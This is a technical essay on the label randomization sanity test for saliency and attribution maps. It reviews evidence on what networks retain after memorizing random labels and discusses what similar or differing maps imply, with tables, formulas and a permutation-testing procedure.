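Anagnostidis and colleagues measured how much information about the true classes a ResNet-18 retains after memorizing random CIFAR-10 labels without data augmentation. The network had four convolutional stages followed by a small fully connected part, the projector. For a given layer, they predicted each test image's class as the most common true class among its 20 nearest neighbours in the training set, measuring distance in that layer's activations. Random guessing would be correct for 10% of the images.

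| Layer | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 36.9% | 34.3% |
| Stage 2 | 36.4% | 33.5% |
| Stage 3 | 36.5% | 30.4% |
| Stage 4 | 36.2% | 14.9% |
| Output of the convolutional part | 40.2% | 12.4% |
| Hidden layer of the projector | 38.4% | 10.5% |
| Class scores | 24.2% | 10.5% |

The early stages lost little information about the true classes, but they had only ever been as good as random filters. From the fourth stage on, that information was almost gone. Grad-CAM takes its feature maps from this part of the network, so its maps should change a great deal when the labels are random. They did change in the 2018 experiment, which is consistent with this prediction but does not test it, because that network was much smaller and the images were of digits and clothes.

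Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, reached a more surprising result. For each class, their probe finds the directions that account for 99% of the variance in a layer's activations. It then assigns a new image to the class whose directions form the smallest angle with the image's activations. They trained networks on fully random labels and afterwards built the probe with the true labels:

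| Network and data | Network's own test accuracy | Probe's test accuracy | Accuracy on random training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 9.8% | 95% | 100% |
| Convolutional network, Fashion MNIST | 10.1% | 69% | 83% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 4% | 98% |

The perceptron had memorized every label, yet its last hidden layer still separated the ten digits. The Fashion MNIST network is weaker evidence because it had not memorized enough labels to meet the label randomization test's 95% criterion.

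The probe could be accurate even if training on random labels taught the network nothing about digits, because the probe itself learned the true classes from their labels, and even simple classifiers do well on raw MNIST pixels. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore repeated the procedure on untrained networks, which also scored well. The trained networks usually scored higher, and in every case they did so in at least one layer. Ketha and Ramaswamy take this as evidence that training on random labels improves the classification that the layers can support. However, requiring improvement in only one of several layers is a lenient standard.

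In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025), the comparison with untrained networks came out the other way. The networks had a single hidden layer and learned from MNIST with true labels, with random labels, or not at all. To compare two sets of activations A and B, the study finds each image's nearest neighbour in A and looks up that neighbour's rank in B, where rank 0 is the nearest image. For N images, the information imbalance is

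Δ(A → B) = (2/N) · (average rank in B)

Δ(A → B) is near 0 if neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, and near 1 if the two are unrelated. If Δ(A → B) is smaller than Δ(B → A), A contains more information than B. In the larger networks tested, with 20 or 30 weights per training image, activations from networks trained on random labels contained less information than activations from networks with random weights. A classifier trained on the true labels also did consistently better using activations from the random-weight networks, though the margin shrank as the networks grew.

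Differences in network depth and probe type may explain the disagreement with Ketha and Ramaswamy. The ResNet-18 results agree with Umar and colleagues, since every layer of that network did worse after training than before. On balance, networks trained on random labels without augmentation seem to preserve some of the class structure already in the images but add little to it.

On MNIST, that structure survives even in the late layers. Attribution maps from a network trained on permuted labels may therefore resemble those from a network trained on true labels more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, even for methods that read late layers. Most published label tests that apply widely used methods to images used MNIST or similarly simple data.

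Partly random labels change a network less than fully random ones. In very wide networks, Umar and colleagues found that training with moderate label noise produced hidden layers nearly equivalent to those trained on true labels. Most of the difference appeared in the class scores, even in a CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional stages. Shuffling only some of the labels may therefore hardly change the feature maps that Grad-CAM uses, in which case any change in its heatmaps would come mostly from the weights αₖ.

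### Augmentation changes the picture

With augmentation, the same ResNet-18 learned good features from random labels. Anagnostidis and colleagues report these nearest-neighbour accuracies for the output of its convolutional part:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 16.6% | 4.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Random labels with augmentation | 76.2% | 42.7% | 33.4% |
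| True labels | 83.6% | 50.5% | 38.3% |
| True labels with augmentation | 91.3% | 68.2% | 46.6% |

The network still fitted every random label, but only in the projector. A nearest-neighbour classifier built from the random labels did well in the projector but no better than guessing in the convolutional part, while one built from the true labels showed the opposite pattern.

Augmentation helps because the altered copies of an image resemble one another, so the network can fit them all by ignoring the alterations. Supplying more images of the same true class under one label does not have the same effect. In a control experiment, the researchers gave each of 1,000 images 50 "copies" that were really different photographs of the same true class, all with the same random label. The features reached only 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation of 1,000 images.

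The researchers divided the average distance between the features of two altered copies of an image by the average distance between the features of different images. The ratio was 0.99 for networks trained on random labels without augmentation, so the features of two copies of one image were about as far apart as those of two unrelated images. With augmentation, the ratio fell to 0.68, almost the same as for true labels with augmentation (0.69).

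A label randomization test with strong augmentation would therefore compare two networks whose convolutional layers can both tell objects apart well. Grad-CAM could highlight the object in both, since only the layers above its feature maps would have memorized the labels. Gradient maps might also look more alike. This is another reason to train without augmentation, which also makes training take much longer. If the deployed model needs augmentation, similar maps are weaker evidence against the attribution method.

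### Traces of single images

Networks trained on true labels also retain information about individual training images. Becker and colleagues placed their random-label output layers, or heads, after every block of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The transformer itself learned only the true labels. The head after the first block predicted almost none of the random labels correctly, but heads after later blocks were far more accurate.

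The heads could not fit the random labels using an untrained network's activations, even when the researchers froze the network and trained a head from scratch. The late layers must therefore have learned to separate individual images during ordinary training. The early activations are closer to the original image and should contain at least as much detail, but apparently in a form that a single linear layer cannot use.

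Networks thus memorize single images to varying degrees, and both networks in a label randomization test probably do so to some extent in their late layers. It is unclear how this affects the maps, because the class scores may not use everything that a separate head can read, and these networks never trained on permuted labels. If the scores do use this information, a true-label network's maps for training images could include details that only identify the image. Comparing the test's results on training and test images would show whether this matters.

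Arpit and colleagues looked for traces of single images in another way. Their loss sensitivity is the amount by which changing a training image would alter the average loss later in training:

gₓᵗ = ‖∂Lₜ/∂x‖₁

Here Lₜ is the loss after t updates, x is an image used in an earlier update, and the bars mean the sum of absolute values. Computing this value requires working backwards through all the updates in between. The experiment used a tiny network with two layers of 16 units and 1,000 MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Nearly all images had a high value when the data was random, compared with only some when it was real.

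Loss sensitivity has a formula similar to that of gradient saliency, but it measures how an image affected the network through training, while a saliency map shows how a trained network's output responds to its input image. The random data in this comparison were also random inputs, not real images with shuffled labels. The result fits the idea that a memorizing network depends on every example, but it gives no direct prediction for maps in the label randomization test.

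### Between and beyond the training images

Arpit and colleagues also studied the boundaries between classes. They call an image critical if changing its pixels by at most 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, can change the predicted class. A change that small is invisible. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the share of critical images in the validation set was much higher after training on random labels than on true ones. This share rose during training and then levelled off.

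Memorizing networks thus divide the space of images more finely, and their class scores probably change direction over shorter distances. Their gradient maps should be noisier, and vary more between similar images, than those of true-label networks. SmoothGrad might be affected too, because its recommended noise of about 25 to 50 brightness levels could make it average over many small regions with unrelated gradients. The comparison with 0.3 is rough, because random noise moves an image towards a boundary much less efficiently than a change chosen for that purpose.

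To measure how much their 20 memorizing networks disagreed, Attri and Guth used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD = H(p̄) − (1/20) Σₘ H(pₘ)

where pₘ is network m's list of class probabilities for an image, p̄ is the average of the 20 lists, and H is the entropy, which is 0 for a fully confident prediction and ln 10 for an even spread over ten classes. If all networks confidently give the same answer, both terms are 0. If each is confident but their answers spread evenly over the ten classes, the divergence has its maximum, ln 10 or 2.30.

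When the 20 networks were trained on random labels, their predictions on the training images diverged for a while and then agreed almost perfectly. On test images, the networks became more confident and disagreed more as training continued. The predicted class of a test image was spread evenly over the ten classes across different starting weights, so two of these networks agree on only about one test image in ten. Networks trained on true labels disagreed little on the training or test images.

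The networks' disagreement on new images is evidence against the idea that a memorizing network works like a lookup table that returns the label of the most similar training image. Lookup tables that all measured similarity the same way would give the same answers to new images. The networks disagreed even more on new inputs when Attri and Guth replaced the images with random pixels.

This predicts that two permuted-label networks will produce dissimilar maps of test images, especially if each map explains its own network's prediction. Maps of training images may not be much more similar, because networks can agree at every training point and still have different gradients there. For example, f(x) = 0 and g(x) = sin(πx) are equal at every whole number, but the slope of f there is 0 and the slope of g is π or −π. Attri and Guth compared predictions, not gradients, so how much the gradients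 differ in practice is unknown.

Low similarity between permuted-label networks (PP) can produce a misleading pass, so researchers should measure PP separately for training and test images before interpreting a pass.

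## What follows when the maps are similar

An attribution method fails the label randomization test when the two networks' maps are similar. The maps then give no evidence about the learned link between inputs and labels, because a network without that link produces similar maps. A stronger conclusion is that the method misreports the network. This also requires assuming that the two networks use different pixels, which is doubtful on many datasets.

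### The premises of each conclusion

The modest conclusion has two premises:

- The true-label network learned a general link between inputs and labels, and the permuted-label network did not.
- The two networks' maps look the same.

Test accuracy supports the first premise and the comparison of maps supports the second. The conclusion then follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. For a reader who sees a map without knowing which network produced it,

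P(link | map) / P(no link | map) = [P(link) / P(no link)] · [P(map | link) / P(map | no link)]

If both networks are equally likely to produce the map, the last fraction is 1 and the reader learns nothing from the map. The reader learns only slightly more when the maps are nearly identical. Suppose the odds of a link are 4 to 1 beforehand, and 90% of the true-label network's maps look sensible, compared with 80% of the permuted-label network's. Seeing a sensible map then raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, or the probability from 80% to 82%.

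How much a map reveals also depends on what the reader looks at. In the 2018 experiment, integrated gradients kept the outline of the digit but changed the signs. Such maps may still be useful to someone who reads the signs, though not to someone who looks only at the outline.

If a region is highlighted in both networks' maps, the highlighting is no evidence that the region connects the image with its correct label. But the map might have looked different if the network had learned another link, such as one based on a hospital's tag in the corner of a scan instead of on the lungs. The label randomization test can't detect this, because it compares a network that learned a link between images and labels with one that learned none.

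The stronger conclusion has three premises:

- The two networks' maps look the same.
- The networks use different pixels to compute the score that the maps explain.
- Accurate maps of networks that use different pixels look different.

If all three hold, at least one of the two maps is wrong, but the argument does not show which. A method could describe the true-label network correctly and fail only on the memorizing one, so calling the method unreliable for ordinary networks requires a further assumption.

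If the two networks use the same pixels, identical maps can both be accurate without showing how each network learned to link those pixels to the labels. Similarly, an eye tracker might record two students reading the same words of an exam question, even though one understands the subject and the other has memorized the answers. The recording would be accurate, but it would not reveal which student understands the subject.

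Published accounts do not always distinguish between the two conclusions. Adebayo and colleagues draw the modest one in their CT-scan example. Sarpong and Commey go further and write that an attribution that stays the same is not sensitive to what the model has learned. This doesn't follow, because the network trained on permuted labels has also learned something, and both networks may have learned to use the same pixels.

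Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues go further in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), saying that maps from a network trained on random labels should contain no information and should not highlight anything useful for the original task. But a network that has memorized the label of a handwritten digit has to respond to that digit, so a map that left the digit out would be wrong. They consider a similar demand on untrained networks probably too strong, noting that a random convolutional network with a trained linear layer on top reaches 4% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%. That reservation applies even more to a network that has memorized its training set.

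### A reviewer's objection

One of the three people who reviewed the paper by Adebayo and colleagues for NeurIPS 2018 was not fully convinced by the label test. The reviewer suggested that the features that help to classify an image might be the same ones that help to memorize it, though one would hope to see some difference. After the researchers replied, the reviewer raised the paper's rating to 8 but still wanted a thorough discussion of the label test. The reviewer also wanted more results on ImageNet because MNIST has a special structure, but the published label test includes no ImageNet results.

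The objection challenges the premise that the two networks use different pixels. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the dog's face and markings distinguish it from a cat, but they also distinguish this photograph from most others in the training set, so both networks could use them. The grass looks much the same in many photographs and helps little with either task. But a memorizing network could instead use a twig or an odd shadow, which identifies the photograph without revealing anything about dogs. How much the pixels overlap depends on the data and the networks. Some overlap is likely, given the evidence that early layers can be much alike after training on true and random labels.

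The reviewer made a related point about edges. Adebayo and colleagues had analysed a tiny network that applies one filter w of 3 by 3 pixels across an image x, followed by a ReLU, and adds up the results:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w∗x)ᵢⱼ)

The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights connecting it to active units. Within an evenly coloured region, all units are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, only some units are active, so the gradient changes and the edge shows in the map. Adebayo and colleagues used this to explain why some attribution methods resemble edge detectors. The reviewer answered that such a network does little more than detect edges and pool locally, so a map that shows edges may be correct. The gradient in this example is exact, and two networks with different filters can both have accurate maps that highlight the same edges.

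Binder and colleagues found another reason not to assume that a method insensitive to randomization misrepresents the network. Guided backpropagation did poorly in their weight randomization test, as it had in 2018. Yet it clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred parts of the image and checked how well the maps predicted the effect on the network's output.

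### Images with a constant background

In some datasets, two accurate maps have to overlap. For example, if the object always lies within the same 20 pixels of a 100-pixel image, the other 80 may have the same grey value in every image. Pixels that never vary can't help distinguish classes or individual images, so both networks can use only the 20 pixels where the object appears.

An attribution method that replaces one pixel at a time with grey makes this easy to see:

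Eᵢ = S(x) − S(x with pixel i set to grey)

For a background pixel, the replacement changes nothing, so the score is zero in any network. Integrated gradients with a grey baseline also gives zero. Suppose every object pixel gets a nonzero score and the two networks' scores on the object are unrelated. The absolute maps then have a rank correlation of 0.98, by the formula from the worked example with a sparse image. If each map shows only its ten highest scores, the two maps share five pixels on average, compared with one if the scores were spread over the whole image.

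The correlation could be much lower if the two networks used separate parts of the object. Otherwise, a method could lower it only by scoring background pixels, which would be wrong. High similarity between absolute maps is therefore not evidence of a faulty method here.

The verdict rule can account for this through F, the similarity of unrelated maps. For such images, researchers should calculate F by shuffling each map's scores within the object. In the example, this gives F = 0.98, so the test counts as uninformative. If F were set to 0, the rule would fail an accurate method.

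The plain gradient behaves differently because it measures what would happen if a background pixel changed, even though none ever does. In a fully connected network, the weights attached to always-black pixels keep their starting values, which can add noise to the background of the gradient map. If the two networks start from different weights, this noise makes their maps less alike, so the gradient may pass the test for a reason unrelated to the labels.

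MNIST is close to this example but does not match it exactly. The corners of its images are always black, but a pixel that is black in a 3 may be white in an 8, so the gap on the left side of a 3 helps identify the digit. An accurate map can therefore give weight to black pixels near the strokes, and the two networks can differ more.

Photographs rarely have constant backgrounds, but networks may respond weakly to parts of them. Binder and colleagues considered a network whose lower layers φ stay the same while the layers above them, g, receive random weights:

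φ does not respond to xᵢ ⇒ g(φ(x)) does not respond to xᵢ, for any g

If a network's lower layers respond weakly to a pixel, any accurate map must give that pixel a low score, whatever the upper layers do. When the upper layers of a trained VGG16 were randomized, the surface of a lake and the grass stayed irrelevant in the maps, while the outline of a fish and people's facial features kept their scores. The two networks in a label test do not share their lower layers, but if both learn early filters that respond weakly to smooth surfaces, their accurate maps will be similar there too.

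### Yona and Greenfeld on the choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld developed the objection into a general criticism of how researchers had chosen their tasks. They studied only the weight randomization test, so their comparison network was untrained.

They describe the test with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. It has four variables: the task T (a distribution of images and their labels), the image X, the choice M between a trained and an untrained network, and the saliency map S. The map depends on the image and the network. The task determines which images occur and what the trained network learns. Apart from the direct arrow from M to S, this leaves a second route between them:

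M ← T → X → S

Yona and Greenfeld call this confounding by the task. On MNIST, where an image contains nothing but the digit, similar maps could be a consequence of the task. Their remedy is to compare the maps within each task and average over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is an untrained network. The 2018 experiments correspond to an average over natural tasks only. Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to restrict the average this way when the aim is to rule out a method altogether.

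"Confounding" is not quite the right word for what the graph shows. The formula holds the image fixed, and fixing X blocks the path from T through X to S. The experimenter also chooses between the trained and the untrained network regardless of the task. The task instead changes the size of the effect, because networks trained on different tasks have different maps. The criticism is better understood as a sound warning against generalizing from one task.

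To show that the task matters, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which the correct map was known, and made maps with the gradient and guided backpropagation:

| Images | What the network learned to predict | Accuracy | Maps of the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, half of them without their bottom half | Whether the digit is intact | Perfect | Clearly different from the untrained network's |
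| MNIST digits with an added rectangle, an added circle or nothing | Which addition, if any | 0.99 | Highlight the added shape |
| The same images | The digit | 0.99 | Highlight the digit |
| Pairs of ImageNet photographs | The class of one of the two photographs | About 0.77 | Highlight the photograph that determines the label |

The half-deleted digits show how the formula works. If this task and ordinary digit recognition are equally likely, an intact digit comes from ordinary recognition with probability ⅔, since that task produces twice as many intact digits. For such an image,

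Λ(x) = ⅔ · [S(x; M_digit) − S(x; M′)] + ⅓ · [S(x; M_half) − S(x; M′)]

For guided backpropagation, the 2018 experiments had found that the first difference was about zero. The second difference was clearly not zero, so the method does respond to the network's weights.

The paired photographs, such as the espresso and the baboon, came from ten ImageNet classes split into two groups of five. The label was always the class from the first group, here the espresso, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.2. Yona and Greenfeld started with a pretrained ResNet18. Its maps highlighted both photographs until they trained it on the pairs.

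Guided backpropagation did as well as the gradient on all these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient, and that it may be too weak to distinguish the existing methods. Their evidence is example pictures for two methods, without similarity scores. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, accepts the criticism. On this view, a failed weight test shows that the network's architecture can produce convincing maps for a particular combination of method and task, but not that the method is insensitive to weights in general.

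### From random weights to permuted labels

The criticism of MNIST applies more strongly to the label test because a network that has memorized a label for every digit image must respond to the digit, while an untrained network may not respond to it much.

The formula needs one change, a separate comparison network M′ₜ for each task, because a permuted-label network has memorized the images of a particular task. In the weight test, the same untrained network M′ can serve for every task.

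The experiment with added shapes is closer to a label test than to a weight test. Two of its networks were trained on the same kind of images, but one had labels describing the shape and the other had labels describing the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, which contradicts any general claim that the method ignores what the labels are about. The experiment does not show how the method behaves on a network that memorizes its labels, because both sets of labels followed a rule.

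The paired photographs would make a good label test, although Yona and Greenfeld did not train a network on permuted labels. A network trained on the true labels needs only the espresso. A network that memorizes random labels could recognize the pair by the baboon instead, so an accurate map of it might highlight either photograph. Researchers could force this network to use both by placing every photograph in several pairs with different random labels, so that neither photograph alone determines the label. The two networks would then use different pixels by design, and similar maps would support the stronger conclusion. Both networks would have to start from random weights, not from a pretrained ResNet18.

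The half-deleted digits would also distinguish the two networks. A network can tell whether a digit is intact just by detecting ink in the bottom half. It has to use the top half to memorize random labels for the damaged digits, since the rest of the image is blank.

### Replies to the objection

The objection does not affect the modest conclusion. Even if both networks use exactly the same pixels and the method identifies them correctly, the map looks the same whether or not the network has learned a link between images and their labels. A defender of the method can say that the map is accurate, but cannot use it as evidence of what that link is.

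Another reply is that two networks confined to the same pixels can still use them in opposite directions, which the signs of the scores can show. In *A Note about*, parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from positive to negative as the researchers randomized the weights, although the outline stayed the same. Signs also depend on the class. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows gradient-times-input maps of one MNIST image for several classes. Pixels typical of a 7 count in favour of "7", and pixels that don't belong in a 7 count against it.

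A permuted-label network has not learned such a concept of a 7, since its examples of "7" were a random mixture of digits. Gu and Tresp (2019) found in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* that memorizing networks also differ in what they learn from one run to the next, so there is no reason to expect the signs in their maps to match those of a true-label network. If signed maps for the true class are still similar, shared pixels do not fully explain the similarity, and the stronger conclusion becomes more plausible.

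This reasoning is weaker when each map explains its own network's prediction. Completeness usually makes the integrated-gradients scores for the predicted class sum to a positive number. Both maps may therefore be mostly positive on the digit, even if one network has recognized it and the other has memorized it.

Guided backpropagation is the main candidate for the stronger conclusion, because in 2018 its signed map for the network trained on permuted labels still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The method discards negative signals at every ReLU, so some of this agreement may come from the method itself. But the evidence is a few pictures of digits, with no stated class.

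The third reply to the method's critics is that similar maps on one dataset do not show that a method ignores labels on every dataset. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that integrated gradients kept the outline of MNIST digits after label randomization but gave quite different maps for film reviews. In their weight test on the same reviews, the median similarity between the original and randomized maps was close to zero. The result for integrated gradients on either images or text is therefore no reason to trust or reject it on the other.

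### Three uses of maps

By the invariance argument of Adebayo and colleagues, whether similar maps matter depends on what the maps are for.

**Finding a spurious cue.** A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. Suppose that most of the pneumonia patients in a set of chest X-rays came from one hospital, which puts a metal tag in the corner of its images. A network might learn to predict pneumonia from the tag, and a user will suspect this if the network's map highlights the tag. But the map is not evidence for the suspicion if the map of a permuted-label network highlights the tag just as strongly, because that network cannot have learned that the tag predicts pneumonia. When the two networks' maps are similar, they therefore cannot be used to find spurious cues in the images tested.

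Attribution methods can raise false alarms of this kind, indicating a cue that the network does not use, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more favorable assessment of some explanation methods.

If neither network's map highlights the tag, the user cannot be sure that the true-label network ignores it, because the method may have missed the tag. To check this, the user needs a network known to use it, as in tests with planted features. The user can conclude even less from similar maps on images without any cue. Guided backpropagation failed on ordinary MNIST digits, but it picked out the added shapes in Yona and Greenfeld's experiment.

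*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) tested whether attribution maps can help find mislabelled training examples. It compared maps of the same training image from two networks, one trained with the correct label for that image and one with a wrong label. The maps looked similar for every method tested, so they are unlikely to help find such examples. They may still be accurate, since the image contains the same object whatever its label.

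Similar maps most clearly rule out using the attribution method to explain a diagnosis. A doctor who asks why a network diagnosed pneumonia wants to know what in the scan indicates the disease. A map that would look the same if the network had memorized random diagnoses cannot show this. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians saw explainability as a way to justify their clinical decisions, but such a map cannot justify them.

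*Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) expects any plausible method to give substantially different maps after the labels have been permuted. This is a reasonable requirement for explaining diagnoses, but a method that fails it may still be accurate. In an example from the 2018 study, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of the same network with random weights. Bones are the most prominent structures in such an X-ray, so both networks may actually respond to them. The map still cannot justify the estimated age, because it would look almost the same without any training.

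**Locating an object.** Similar maps do not rule out this use, because finding an object may not require knowing its label. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, located objects with both trained and untrained networks. Their main procedure sums all the feature maps in the last layer and marks the positions where the sum is above average. They also tried class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM that weights the feature maps by the output layer's weights for a class. They judged predicted boxes by the same overlap rule as the sonar study. CUB-200 is a collection of bird photographs.

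| Procedure, using ResNet-50 | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, untrained | CUB-200, trained | CUB-200, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of feature maps | 51.9% | 48.2% | 44.8% | 41.8% |
| CAM | 52.9% | 33.8% | 50.0% | 26.0% |

A box around the whole image is correct for 38.8% of the ImageNet images and 19.1% of the CUB-200 bird images. With the sum of feature maps, the untrained network achieved 72% of the trained network's improvement over this baseline on ImageNet and 88% on CUB-200. CAM depended much more on training, but with the trained network it was only one percentage point better than the sum of feature maps on ImageNet. A method that depends little on training can therefore find objects about as well as one that depends on it much more.

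Cao and Wu suspect that backgrounds have less texture than objects, which makes ReLUs more likely to switch off there. When they replaced the ReLUs with sigmoids, which never switch off completely, the untrained network's accuracy on the birds fell from 41.8% to 22.6%. They did not test networks trained on permuted labels, and the sum of feature maps does not explain any class score. But the results show that an architecture can locate objects without learning any labels.

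A method that produces similar maps for networks trained on true and random labels may still help a user find prominent objects. But if a picture shows an espresso next to a baboon, the method can't show which of the two led the network to answer "espresso", because that depends on the link between images and labels, which has little effect on the maps.

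## What follows when the maps differ, and tests that show more

Passing the label randomization test is weak evidence that an attribution method explains anything. The two networks' maps can differ for reasons unrelated to what either network learned, and a map that changes can still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Noise that passes the test

A procedure could add up all the weights of a network, use the sum to seed a random number generator, and return one random number for each pixel. Different weights give a different seed, so the maps for a true-label and a permuted-label network would have a rank correlation of about zero. The procedure would pass both the label and weight randomization tests, even though its maps don't depend on the image.

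Binder and colleagues advise using the weight test's score only to decide whether randomization has any effect, and never to rank the methods that pass, because noisy maps can have a low SSIM. Their advice also applies to the label test, which uses the same similarity measures.

A seed control exposes the procedure, because two true-label networks with different starting weights also get unrelated maps. TT is then about zero and the test is uninformative. But a small change defeats this control. Let the seed depend on the image and on the class that the network predicts for it, so that networks with the same answer get the same noise. On MNIST, two true-label networks with 99% accuracy agree on at least 98% of the test images, so TT is about 0.98. A permuted-label network agrees with any other network on about one test image in ten, which makes TP and PP about 0.10. The share of similarity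 lost is

L = (0.98 − 0.10) / 0.98 = 0.90

and the procedure passes easily. Its maps depend on the network's answer but contain no information about which pixels led to it.

### Other reasons why maps differ

Real methods have milder versions of these faults. Their maps can vary with the starting weights or change because the two networks predict different classes. Gradients in ReLU networks are also statistically much like noise. Binder and colleagues expect this to affect gradient times input as well and, to a lesser degree, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

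Randomizing a single layer can bring the rank correlation almost to zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found this with integrated-gradients maps when they randomized only the last layer of an Inception network. The correlation stayed near zero as they randomized the rest, so it could not distinguish a network with one randomized layer from a fully randomized one.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* shows how much the verdict can depend on the measure. It compared maps of the same Fashion MNIST images from two networks of one architecture, one trained on Fashion MNIST and the other on handwritten digits:

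| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The gradient maps have a rank correlation near zero but are fairly similar by SSIM. The comparison has no seed control, so two networks trained on Fashion MNIST that differ only in their random seed might also have produced maps with a correlation that low. Guided backpropagation's 0.51 could mean that the method responds too little to training, or only that its maps contain less noise.

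### Combining the label and weight tests

Running both randomization tests narrows down the possible explanations:

| Weight test | Label test | What this suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The maps may reflect the learned link between images and labels, but they may also be noise | Gradient, Grad-CAM, the noise procedure |
| Pass | Fail | The maps depend on something that training produces whatever the labels are | The constructed method below |
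| Fail | Pass | The two tests may have used different standards, or randomizing the weights may have changed the network very little | Guided backpropagation comes closest |
| Fail | Fail | The maps come mainly from the image or the architecture, at least on this task | Edge detector |

The examples of real methods come from experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018. Integrated gradients and gradient times input belong in the first row of the table if judged by the signs of their scores, but in the last row if judged by the visible outline. A failure in either test may also be specific to the task, as Yona and Greenfeld showed for random weights.

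Failing the weight test but passing the label test seems contradictory, since a network with random weights has learned less than one that memorized permuted labels. Guided backpropagation came close to this result in 2018, when its maps changed visibly under permuted labels but not under random weights.

The combination can also arise when the weight test randomizes only part of the network. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the output of a ResNet-34, a network with skip connections that carry signals around a layer unchanged. The class scores before and after were clearly correlated, and the maps hardly changed. This was correct, because the network's behaviour had hardly changed either. Retraining on permuted labels would have altered the whole network. Researchers should therefore check how much the randomization changed the class scores before blaming the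 method for a failed weight test.

### A method that ignores classes

A constructed example shows what the label test can detect that the weight test cannot. Suppose that a method ignores the class scores and reports only how strongly the first layer responds to an image. With wₖ as the weight vector of unit k, the total response is

A(x) = Σₖ (wₖ·x)² = xᵀWx, where W = Σₖ wₖwₖᵀ

and the method gives pixel i the score

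Eᵢ = xᵢ · (Wx)ᵢ

These scores sum to A(x). The matrix W describes how widely the weights spread in each direction. Maennel and colleagues found that this spread has a similar shape whether a network is trained on true or random labels. If W were exactly the same in both networks, their maps would be identical for every image. In an untrained network, the weights spread equally in all directions, so W is a multiple of the identity matrix and each score is proportional to xᵢ².

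Take images of three pixels in which the first two tend to be bright together. Let W have the rows (5, 4, 0), (4, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in both trained networks, and let it be the identity matrix in the untrained one. For the image x = (1, 2, 3), the scores are:

| Network | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true labels | 13 | 28 | 9 |
| Trained on permuted labels | 13 | 28 | 9 |
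| Untrained | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The rank correlation between the trained and untrained maps is −0.5, so the method passes the weight test. The two trained maps have a correlation of 1, so the method fails the label test. Someone who ran only the weight test would correctly conclude that the maps reflect what the network learned, but would not find out that the network learned it from the images alone, or that the map is the same whichever class a user asks about.

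Binder and colleagues used a realistic method similar to this one when they explained the summed activations of layer 12 in VGG-16. Even without a class score, the maps gave low scores to lakes and grass. The experiment did not include a network trained on permuted labels, so it is unclear how such maps would do in the label randomization test.

### A null distribution for each feature

The label test compares whole maps. With many permuted-label networks, researchers can also test each feature separately, using a procedure that Altmann and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance*, developed for other models. One of these was the random forest, which combines many decision trees and tends to favour categorical variables with many categories. Such a variable offers the trees many ways to split the data, so it can look important even when the labels are random. The correction compares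 each feature with its own importance under shuffled labels:

1. Train the model on the true labels and record the importance of each feature.
2. Shuffle the labels, train a new model and record the importances again. Repeat this m times.
3. Compare each feature's true-label importance with its m values from the shuffled labels. These values are its null distribution, the importance it receives when the labels carry no information.

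*Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* points out that shuffling the labels leaves the correlations between features untouched. The same procedure could correct saliency maps. Methods that multiply by the input give pixels near the centre of an MNIST image high absolute scores whatever the labels are. The null distributions for those pixels would also be high, so only scores above that level would count. Each map should first be scaled to the same total, because the class scores of networks that memorize shuffled labels may be steeper everywhere.

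Let b be the number of shuffled runs in which the feature's importance is at least as high as with the true labels. The p-value is then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If the labels are irrelevant, then with m permutations the true-label importance is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. The smallest possible p-value with 18 permutations is therefore 1/19, or 0.053, so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 permutations.

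Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warn against the common shortcut of dividing b by m. With 20 permutations, b/m is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1. That happens by chance with probability 2/21, so the actual error rate is 9.5%, not 5%. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the correct formula is exact under certain conditions, mainly that no permutation repeats another or the original labelling. With thousands of labels, a repeat is practically impossible.

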